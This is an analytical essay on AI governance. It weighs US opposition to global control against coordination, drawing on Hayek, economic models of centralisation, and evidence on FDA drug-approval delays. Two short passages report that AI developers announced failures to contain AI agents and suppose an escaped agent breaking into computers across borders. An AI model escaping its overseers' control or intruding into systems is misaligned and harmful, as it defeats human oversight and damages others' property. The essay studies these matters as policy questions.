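# Would central control hold back beneficial AI adoption? The arguments, and the case for international coordination

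## The claim and what it means

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies steer how artificial intelligence (AI) is built and used. Much of the debate is about who should decide. One authority could hold the power to permit and forbid, or many authorities could each keep that power and align their rules by agreement. Governments could also leave most decisions to the firms, hospitals, schools and people who use the technology, and step in when something goes wrong. The United States government took a firm public position on this question in 2025 and 2026, and a speech in New Delhi includes a very short statement of it.

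Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the speech on 20 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a yearly series of international meetings on AI. According to the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, in the belief that AI adoption "cannot lead to a brighter future" under "bureaucracies and centralized control". That same morning, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had said that a new UN panel of 40 experts aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

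Kratsios gave several reasons. He warned that the world left the promise of nuclear power unrealised for decades and could do the same with AI. He said worries about risk, such as those over climate and equity, "become excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization" and, in the name of safety, raise the danger that somebody will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks weakens competition, entrenches incumbents and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. Finally, he said governance has to serve particular people with particular needs, "and so it must be local". Most of these reasons would count against a national ministry as much as against a UN agency, since a ministry can also protect incumbents or abuse its power, and national governments license reactors.

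The speech also lists obstacles to AI adoption, and central control is not among them. For the United States, Kratsios named two main limits, a lack of public trust and a lack of regulatory certainty and clarity. He said policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest, some of them regulatory, are "necessary to earn the public's trust", and the administration wants Congress to write a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property and prevents censorship. He would provide certainty and clarity through rules for particular sectors and uses, updated from existing ones. In his account, developing countries also face the cost of data centres, chips and power, and a shortage of the technical skill needed to put AI tools to work. Of these obstacles, uncertainty about rules is closest to the complaint about bureaucracy, but a strict rule that everyone understands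 removes uncertainty about as well as a lax one does.

Kratsios had been plainer about the limits of deregulation ten weeks earlier, when he opened a meeting of technology ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, in Montréal in December 2025. According to Fox News, he mostly urged governments to clear away obstacles and avoid "undue regulatory burdens", but he also said that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation". In New Delhi he left out that sentence but repeated, almost word for word, the one that had followed it, about frameworks that protect the public and so earn its trust. In June 2026, according to IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026), Kratsios added that the benefits would not arrive in full until ordinary Americans, especially young people, could access and understand the technology.

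*Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that the United States signed the summit's closing declaration, which refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, after not joining the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Brookings sees this as a possible sign that the US government will accept soft cooperation while refusing binding international rules and new international bodies. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, traces the refusal partly to doubt about the danger. Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and an administration that does not expect catastrophe sees little need for a global rule-maker. If CSIS is right, the dispute is partly about how large the risks are, which studies of bureaucracies cannot settle.

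### The terms, with a hospital as the example

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that looks for early signs of cancer in chest scans. Development is the work the company did to build and train the software. Adoption happens at the hospital, when it buys the software, trains its staff and has radiologists use it every day. Kratsios told the summit that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them from outside the United States, so a country can adopt a great deal of AI while developing almost none. Rules can also affect one without the other. A law on how companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, might never apply to the scan software, and a rule on patient data might stop the purchase without slowing any laboratory. Adoption still depends on development, because a tool has to be built before anyone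 can adopt it.

Central control means that one authority decides, by command or permission, what others may build or use. For example, a health ministry might choose the single scan-reading program that every hospital must use, or an agency might ban a program after it has missed tumours. Prior approval is a narrower rule that nobody may use a product until an authority has permitted it. The opposite of prior approval is permissionless innovation, the policy default under which a hospital may try the software without asking and the law deals with harms as they appear.

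Coordination leaves decisions with the authorities that already make them. The health regulators of ten countries might agree on one set of test scans and share the results, and each would still decide for itself whether to approve the software. They might go further and sign a mutual recognition agreement, under which approval in one country counts in the others. That would spare the company nine more rounds of testing, and each regulator would give up only as much of its power to decide as it had agreed to.

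A standard is an agreed technical specification or test, such as a minimum share of tumours that a scan reader must find. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. If the hospital writes the standard into its purchase contract, the vendor has to meet it even though no legislature has voted on it. The American delegation brought a standards project to New Delhi. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists an initiative to develop shared standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The standards are meant to give the public confidence in these agents. The G7 ministers who heard Kratsios in Montréal did something similar for small firms. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) sets out measures that businesses and policymakers can take to speed up the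 use of trustworthy AI. Both are forms of coordination that promote adoption without putting an authority in charge.

In practice, a voluntary measure can work much like a binding one, because a firm that depends on a government's goodwill may not feel free to decline. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the American government their models before release, so that officials can check them for security risks. Under the framework that followed, Axios (2026) reported, officials may have access for up to 30 days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model and noted that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

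Control can also sit at different levels, which complicates the American position. In December 2025 President Trump promised a "One Rule" order that would set up a single national framework for AI because, as Fox News quoted the announcement, no company can be expected to "get 50 Approvals every time they want to do something". He was objecting to decentralised control, with a veto for each of fifty state governments, and his remedy was to centralise it. That could help the maker of the scan reader, since complying with one demanding regulator may cost less than complying with fifty lenient ones. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, had already objected that taking this power from the states denies people self-government and amounts to federal overreach. His objection is close to Kratsios's own argument that governance "must be local", although Kratsios seems to use "local" to mean national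 in the New Delhi speech.

### Four claims in one sentence

Taken literally, the sentence about a brighter future means that no good outcome is possible wherever a central authority oversees the use of AI. A single counter-example would refute this, such as patients in one country living longer because of an AI scan reader that a national agency tested and licensed. Defenders of the claim could reply that people use aircraft and medicines every day under central licensing, but that AI is different because a state that controls a tool for thinking and writing controls far more than a product. This is a serious argument about misuse of power, but it turns the claim into one about likelihood, and the evidence would have to come from what states have done with the control they have.

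Hardly anyone in office defends the absolute version, though Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, comes closest. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that state control over AI gives a government "the power to limit what others may create". According to *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (CNN Chile, 2026), he also promised in that speech never to regulate preventively, which is permissionless innovation as national policy. But he offered companies that operate AI agents a modern legal framework with limited liability, a protection that only a state can grant. He said that advances in AI call for prudence but not fear.

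A more modest claim, that global bodies in particular do harm, fits Kratsios's words best. The White House's summary of the speech puts the sentence about centralized control directly after the call to reject global governance, as the reason for it. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that Kratsios had used the phrase before, at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". President Trump agrees, and told the General Assembly a year later that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" of control. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, takes a milder position. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he is "highly skeptical of supranational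 bodies in the business of governance" but sees potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure. The administration had not decided how far to take such cooperation.

Guterres takes the other side. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that less than an hour before Trump spoke, the Secretary-General asked governments for more oversight and "responsible pacing" of AI. Judging between them requires knowing which harms cross borders, so that national rules cannot reach them, and how international bodies in other fields have performed compared with national agencies given the same task. The powers of a given body also matter. Kratsios described international efforts on AI as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. These are different faults, because a purely symbolic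 forum may waste ministers' time but cannot stop a hospital from buying software.

Others object to prior approval by any authority. In July 2026, Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, said, "There will not be an FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the American agency that licenses medicines. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) gives the reasoning: if a company needed lawyers to get each new model past a central agency, this would put "sand in the gears" and slow progress. Krishnan opposes a general licence for AI models. The FDA already reviews many AI diagnostic tools before companies may sell them to American hospitals, and the sector-by-sector regulation that Kratsios prefers would leave that review in place.

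The useful evidence on prior approval is fairly concrete: how many months it takes, what it costs a small company, and how many bad products it catches that lawsuits and recalls would have caught only after people were hurt. For the scan-reading software, the comparison is between patients whose cancer is missed while the software waits for a permit and patients whose cancer is missed because the software was poor. Evidence against prior approval would not be evidence against other kinds of central control. PYMNTS notes that weeks before Krishnan spoke, the federal government had forced the AI company Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused an OpenAI launch. A single authority made those decisions without a licensing system. For a company that wants to know future rules, such orders may be worse than a permit with a published checklist.

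The broadest claim that evidence could support is that central control usually does more harm than it prevents. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", argues along these lines in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). He puts the American lead over China at six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose it. Elon Musk told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that an approach "relatively free of regulation" is best. In prepared remarks for the G20, which GDN Online carried from Reuters, Kratsios asked countries to sign "Carolina Principles" that would reserve new rules for novel problems. Critics think the burden of regulation is often invented. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is wary of the industry, points out that large parts of the tech industry fought "with all their might" against a Californian safety bill that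 covered only a very narrow class of advanced models.

Sacks's months measure development, so they are weak evidence about whether clinics and small firms use AI well, which is what the New Delhi sentence is about. To test the claim about adoption, researchers would have to compare similar firms or countries with and without a given rule, and do this for many rules, because the claim is about what "usually" happens. They would also have to count the accidents that rules prevented and the tools that nobody built because of them, which no one records.

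## What a central regulator cannot know

One argument against central control is that a central authority cannot know enough to decide well for everyone else, however honest and able its staff are. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could run a whole economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets.

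Hayek argues that no single mind has all the facts needed to find the best use of society's resources. They exist as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. He grants that if one mind had all the relevant facts, a full ranking of what people want, and complete knowledge of the available means, the problem would be one of logic. Since nobody does, he asks whether it is more likely to work to bring all this knowledge to one authority or to give each person the extra information they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

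Hayek's answer depends on what sort of knowledge a decision needs. He accepts that a well-chosen body of experts may command the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. But a lot of useful knowledge is about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a colleague's unused skill, or a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts change from day to day. A central office would see them mostly as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, even though those differences may determine the right decision. So Hayek leaves the decision to the "man on the spot".

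That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's solution is the price system. Suppose a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing what caused the increase.

A radiologist at a hospital buying software that reads scans may know that the night shift uses an older scanner with blurrier images, or that the colleague who double-checks results is leaving in August. A ministry could ask for this information, but it would have to know what to ask, and the answers would soon be out of date. Prices help less here than they do with tin, because a missed tumour does not affect the price of the software unless a court, an insurer or a well-informed buyer makes the vendor pay for it.

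### From planning an economy to regulating AI

Several recent writers apply this argument to AI. One of the bluntest versions is the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026), by Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group. The debate in Washington is over whether Congress or the states should regulate AI, but Depp thinks neither can do it effectively, because no regulator knows "what AI should become". In *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, he adds that people often discover AI's uses, and even its dangers, only by using it. He would rely on customers to leave suppliers whose products are unreliable or unsafe.

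The International Center for Law & Economics takes a more moderate position. Its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recommends that officials apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI while they gather evidence. The reasoning is based on "option value", the value of waiting until more is known. If a rule makes firms spend money they can never recover, repealing it later does not get that money back. The same reasoning supports early action when the harm cannot be undone.

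Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) is an earlier source for much of this argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Thierer's warning against a "precautionary mindset", in which policy is based on fear of hypothetical worst cases and people lose the freedom to experiment. Dickinson, a law professor, also describes what legislators would need to know to write good rules for self-driving cars. Engineers could tell them about sensors and algorithms, but legislators would also need to know how drivers in each town treat traffic rules, how much risk each person accepts, and how local roads and weather affect the cars.

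Dickinson's other example is less convincing. Researchers have studied alcohol for a century and still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, so he asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI. But drinkers do not know the answer either, and when nobody knows, moving the decision from a ministry to a hospital helps only if different people try different things and somebody learns from the results.

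David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of shared ignorance in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms, workers and habits have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a hospital that has used software to read scans for ten years may no longer employ enough radiologists who can manage without it. This dilemma counts as much against waiting as against early rules, though opponents of early rules often cite it. Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong.

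Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, favoured trial and error more firmly. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he criticised the demand for "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try something until they have shown it to be safe. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by making mistakes, so a society that forbids risky trials also loses the safety it would have gained from them. He preferred resilience, the ability to notice harm and recover from it, though he accepted prevention where people can predict a danger well. His approach works best when mistakes are small and show up quickly. It suits an AI scheduling tool that double-books a clinic, but may not suit a scan reader that misses slow-growing tumours, since the patients could take years to fall ill.

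### Which rules the argument counts against

Most regulators do much less than a planning board, which tells a factory what to make, and Hayek did not object to all law. Dickinson quotes his later book *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), which says the rules of a spontaneous order must be "independent of purpose" and apply to an unknown number of people. A law that makes vendors pay for injuries from defective software fits that description, because legislators can pass it without knowing which hospital should buy which program. Even determined opponents of AI regulation accept rules of this type. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* lists bans on killing, poisoning and libel as "general and necessary", but rejects anything further.

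Hayek's argument weighs more against case-by-case prior approval than against liability, because approval requires the authority to know more. A court hears about one injury after it has happened, but a licensing officer has to predict how a product will perform in hundreds of hospitals the officer has never seen. Suppose a scan reader finds 80% of tumours. It would be a poor choice for a hospital whose specialists find 90%, but a very good one for a rural clinic with no specialist. If the agency refuses a licence, neither can use it. The agency may understand the software better than anyone and still not know what each place would use instead.

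A test standard needs mainly scientific knowledge, which Hayek was willing to leave to experts. If the standard only provides a common measurement, the clinic can use the score to decide for itself. A compulsory pass mark brings back some of the problem, because a central regulator has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each extra tumour found. The right number depends on how many people the clinic has to check the alarms.

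L. Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee also start from Hayek but reach a different conclusion from Depp's. In *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, published in Notice & Comment, they write that some of the knowledge regulators need is scattered, and that American agencies collect part of it by inviting public comment on draft rules. Other knowledge, such as how firms will respond to a rule, does not exist yet, so no consultation can supply it. Kiesling and Lee conclude that agencies should still act, but through pilot programmes, scheduled reviews and rules that expire unless renewed. *Artificial Regulation* (2025) grants that regulation can fix market failures and argues that regulators who cannot know what will work end up regulating too little as well as too much. Regulators' lack of knowledge does not by itself show which error is more common.

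### What the person on the spot does not know

A single hospital can also fail to detect problems that pooled reports would reveal. If the vendor claims that its scan reader finds 90% of cancers but the true figure is 84%, a hospital that sees 50 cancers a year would expect five misses and get about eight. The difference could easily be bad luck, and the radiologists would have no good way to tell. If a hundred such hospitals pooled their reports, they would find about 800 misses where they expected 500, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

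Hayek's objection to statistics is weaker here. Two cargoes of tin differ in place and quality, but every hospital may be running an identical copy of the program, so combining their results loses less information. The average could still look fine while the program fails on one older type of scanner, so the reports would need to include the equipment and the patients' ages.

Pooled data would also help the courts. Dickinson describes a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, under which an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. A judge would need to know that average to apply the test, and no single hospital could supply it.

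Developers are the first to learn some things about their systems. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026. Customers could hardly have discovered these failures themselves. A body that gathers such reports does not need the power to ban anything, but it may need the power to demand them, since vendors have little reason to advertise their failures. This narrow form of command gives local users more information for their own decisions.

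### If AI can collect local knowledge

Hayek wrote when most local knowledge stayed in people's heads. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to his conclusion if AI can turn that knowledge into data and a headquarters can process all of it. Their model is about firms and who owns what, with a chain of cafés as one example.

Two managers and a headquarters first agree on who will own each café's premises and ovens. The owner decides how to use them. Each party then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café can earn something even if talks with headquarters fail, which raises her share and gives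 her more reason to make an effort.

Two numbers then settle the matter. The first, λ, is the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies the return on effort. It is at least 1. The other, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well a manager can do alone with her café, as a fraction of what she and headquarters could do with it together. Let *v* be the return on her effort when she and headquarters work with her café only. Leaving out a term that is the same either way, her incentive is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns her own. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

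λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it is owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If a manager could achieve half as much alone (α = 0.5), running things jointly would have to multiply returns by more than 2.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent Hayek's case by assuming that only a café's manager can hold the local knowledge about it, and that the café is useless without that knowledge. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from the other café, because its manager holds the knowledge that makes it valuable. Under central ownership, a manager's incentive no longer depends on λ and falls to *v*/6, so local ownership is better however large the gains from coordination are. If AI can record what the manager knows, headquarters can own the record, and the earlier condition applies again.

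Processing power matters separately. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For ten cafés and α = 0.5, λ must exceed about 8 if headquarters can handle two cafés, but only about 1.6 if it can handle all ten. Better AI raises *K*, so it favours the centre even if the cafés stay the same.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in American retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. The four largest retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Both company histories show decisions moving to the centre. The market shares are weaker evidence, because retailers can grow for many reasons and most of this growth happened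 before modern AI.

The assumptions limit how far the model applies to governments. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. They also assume the parties choose whichever ownership arrangement produces the most, which rules out a headquarters that takes control and abuses it. They exclude partnerships between managers that leave out headquarters. Between governments, such a partnership would be coordination, so the model cannot compare coordination with central control. And a regulator does not own the hospitals it regulates or earn anything when they do well.

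Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe reasons for decisions to stay local. AI may do badly on rare cases with little data, communication takes time, and the law may require a human decision. AI can also spread central expertise, as when a tool that reads scans gives a rural clinic some of a specialist's skill. They expect the forces for centralisation to be stronger overall, but add that local decisions may work better during turbulence and innovation.

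Applied to regulation, the model weakens the claim that a centre can never know enough. A health agency with live data from every scanner in the country would know much that no ministry could have known in 1945. But a software vendor or a hospital chain may well end up holding the data, and the agency would then have to get it from them.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, raised a similar worry in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He rejects the idea that AI could make central planning work, only partly because of what planners cannot know. In the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, he writes, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. Better data would not have helped the victims. But Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep knowledge dispersed when much of humanity gets its information from models run by a few companies.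 Keeping decisions decentralised may therefore require regulation, which turns Hayek's argument "on its head". If Acemoglu is right, central control may emerge even if governments leave AI alone, with a company in control instead of the state.

Hayek's defenders reply that the difficulty was never a shortage of computing power. *AI won’t fix central planning*, the Cosmos Institute's direct answer to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, relies on the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. For example, a bank manager may sense that something is wrong with a borrower without being able to list the cues. Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that AI can collect information, but that some knowledge comes into being only when people act in a particular situation. At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees. DBx (2026), on the blog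 Cafe Hayek, quotes it as saying that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting.

The bank manager is the weaker example. The Cosmos Institute concedes that driving was once a standard case of tacit knowledge and that cars now drive themselves, so it is risky to rely heavily on what machines cannot learn. Its Walkman example is stronger. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. A faster computer could not have supplied the missing knowledge, because customers did not yet know that they wanted the product. A central authority could run its own experiments, but the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* answers that central projects try fewer things at once and that their leaders pick winners only from what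 they can see and value. This seems to me the most durable part of Hayek's case, since it would hold even if AI could read every mind in the country.

### Many authorities that learn from each other

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying alternatives to both a single authority and a pure market. One is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping authorities make decisions and none is in charge of the rest. Her early research compared police forces in American cities. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at direct services such as patrols, while crime laboratories benefited from larger scale. A similar division could suit the scan reader. Each hospital would decide whether and how to use it, and a larger body would test the software and pool reports of missed tumours.

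Kiesling and Lee give an example of learning in such a system. California, Florida and Texas had to decide whether electricity companies could own public charging stations for cars. California split the work between those companies and private operators. Texas generally kept the electricity companies out. Florida let them build networks at their customers' expense, then reversed course in 2024 over concerns about competition. If Florida's original policy was a mistake, it affected only Florida, and other states could see the results.

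*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a federal, polycentric system for governing AI, with checks and balances between people, the state, companies and the most powerful AI systems, which it treats as actors in their own right. The proposal is untested and limited to liberal democracies with market economies, which have courts and local governments that can share power.

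Polycentric governance has drawbacks. A single national rule would eliminate the 50 approvals that President Trump complained about, but it would also end the comparison between states. Learning from that comparison takes some coordination too, because if each state tests scan readers on different images, nobody can tell whose rules worked better. The approach also depends on mistakes staying local. A bad policy on charging stations in Florida does not harm Texas, but an AI agent that escapes its developer's control can break into computers in any country.

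## The cost of waiting for permission

An authority that decides whether people may use a product can err by approving a harmful one or by holding back a good one, either by refusing it or by taking years to approve it.

Officials hear much more about bad approvals than about harmful delays. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, and a reporter can find out who approved it. People who die while the FDA reviews a good drug seldom know that it exists. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, although hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. An official under this pressure has good reason to ask for one more study, even if the delay will probably cause more deaths than the study prevents.

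People can press regulators to move faster when they know what they are waiting for. AIDS patients in the 1980s followed drug trials closely, and in October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs. The agency then sped up its handling of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The people an AI scan reader would save cannot organise like this, because they do not yet know they have cancer.

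### A worked example

Suppose an AI tool would save 1,000 lives a year, and a review takes two years. During the review, 2,000 people die whom the tool would have saved. If there is a 5% chance that the tool has a serious flaw, and the review catches 80% of such flaws, the review has a 4% chance of preventing a disaster.

The review saves more lives than the delay takes only if the flaw would kill more than 50,000 people. The delay causes 2,000 deaths, while the review saves an average of 400 lives if the flaw would kill 10,000 people and 4,000 if it would kill 100,000. A six-month review that caught just as many flaws would cause 500 deaths through delay, so it would be worthwhile for any flaw that could kill more than 12,500.

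These figures assume that nobody stops the disaster once it has begun. If hospitals noticed the flaw and switched the tool off after a tenth of the deaths, the worst case would fall from 100,000 deaths to 10,000, and the review would again do more harm than good. So the case for prior approval is strongest for harms that are very large, slow to show, or impossible to undo.

The example leaves out good tools that the reviewer permanently rejects. If the review also rejects 5% of good tools, and each would have gone on saving 1,000 lives a year for ten more years, that adds an expected loss of 475 lives. But the figure of 1,000 lives a year is a guess and may be too high. Before anyone has tested the tool properly, the estimate probably comes from the company that sells it, and many promising products turn out to do nothing.

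### What the 1962 drug law cost

The best data on the cost of waiting for permission come from medicines, because the United States changed its approval rules sharply in 1962 and economists have studied the result ever since. Under the old law, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the maker had not shown it to be safe. The 1962 amendments removed the time limit, gave the agency control over clinical testing, and required makers to prove that a drug worked.

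Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that American drug companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of this fall was due to the 1962 amendments, he fitted a simple model to the years before them. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions pharmacies sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. It projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the entire fall to the amendments.

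A comparison with Britain showed a similar but somewhat smaller effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, and about half as many in 1966–71. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the damage, because British companies also sold to Americans and would drop a drug if American testing cost too much.

Peltzman concluded that the 25 drugs a year lost because of the law were mostly useful, since few of the drugs sold before it had been worthless. He reasoned that doctors and patients find out whether a drug works by using it, so sales of useless drugs should fall after a few years. But new compounds from 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of sales in their categories both one year and four years after launch.

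Peltzman estimated that, in 1970 terms, the lost benefits were $300–400 million a year and weaker price competition cost about $50 million. On pessimistic assumptions, patients saved $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, but he thought the true saving was less than half that. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all medicines Americans bought.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critical comment on Peltzman's study in the same journal. His use of sales to judge whether drugs work is the step most open to doubt. Many illnesses get better without treatment, so a doctor with thirty patients on a drug may credit it with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Reason magazine, which admired Peltzman's work, expected the FDA's defenders to attack his premise that consumers are the right judges of a drug's effectiveness.

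Some of Peltzman's own data also support the law. He went through the American Medical Association's published drug evaluations and judged that they questioned the value of 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Chance alone would produce a gap like this about 7% of the time. Peltzman accepted that the gap was suggestive, but calculated that even the larger number of doubtful drugs had cost patients much less than the missing drugs would have been worth.

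The 1973 paper also leaves out safety, although public alarm over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, had helped get the amendments passed. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. In a companion study, Peltzman examined unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs and reported that including them made the net loss bigger. But a single disaster can dominate such a calculation, as it does in the worked example, and nobody can say with confidence how many disasters the extra testing prevented.

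*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a 2020 repost from FDAReview.org, concludes that the FDA does more harm than good. Part of its evidence is off-label prescribing, in which doctors use drugs for conditions the FDA never assessed them for. Medicine does manage without central proof of effectiveness in these cases, but each drug has already passed the FDA's safety review for another use, so off-label prescribing cannot show what would happen without any approval.

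In *Peltzman Revisited*, University of Chicago economist Casey Mulligan found that after Congress renewed the fee system for generic drugs in 2017 and lowered the barriers to making them, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. He also estimated that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The pandemic was close to the ideal case for fast approval, because each week of delay led to thousands more deaths and vaccine makers could still run large trials.

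Mulligan also points out that people who are waiting for an approved treatment may use an unapproved one. The same could happen with AI. A patient who cannot get a licensed diagnostic tool may ask a general chatbot instead, so the relevant comparison is between the licensed tool and the chatbot.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for each application. The agency used the money to hire more reviewers, and in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. It still had to find a drug safe and effective before approving it, so the change shows what happens when a regulator applies the same standard but decides sooner.

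The General Accounting Office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Companies later made safety withdrawals of 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before user fees began, and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that one or two drugs could account for the difference.

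In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues compared the gains from faster drug reviews with the harm. They used drug sales to estimate the value of earlier access, and calculated that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm at 56,000 life-years at most, by blaming faster reviews for all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew. Like Peltzman's calculation, theirs has the weakness of inferring a drug's value from its sales. It also omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings.

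*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The last-minute approvals were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons, although the estimate was very imprecise and FDA staff disputed some of the data. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by Nicholas Downing, Nilay Shah and colleagues, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Drugs approved close to the deadline had nearly twice the rate of new safety problems as other drugs. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer.

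Some of the quick approvals were probably easy cases. Still, these results suggest that a well-staffed agency can be much faster without being much less careful, and that the danger comes when reviewers run out of time. Some of the harm that opponents attribute to prior approval may therefore come from having too few reviewers. Understaffing matters even more for AI, because a product can become obsolete during a two-year wait. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build up their capacity to regulate now, since rules tend to lag behind fast-moving technology. They are writing about AI far more powerful than a scan reader, but an agency would need skilled reviewers for either.

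### How far regulation held back nuclear power

Kratsios's example of a technology that people failed to use was nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that reactors prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal plants, which pollute the air. If countries had built more reactors in place of coal plants, fewer people would have died.

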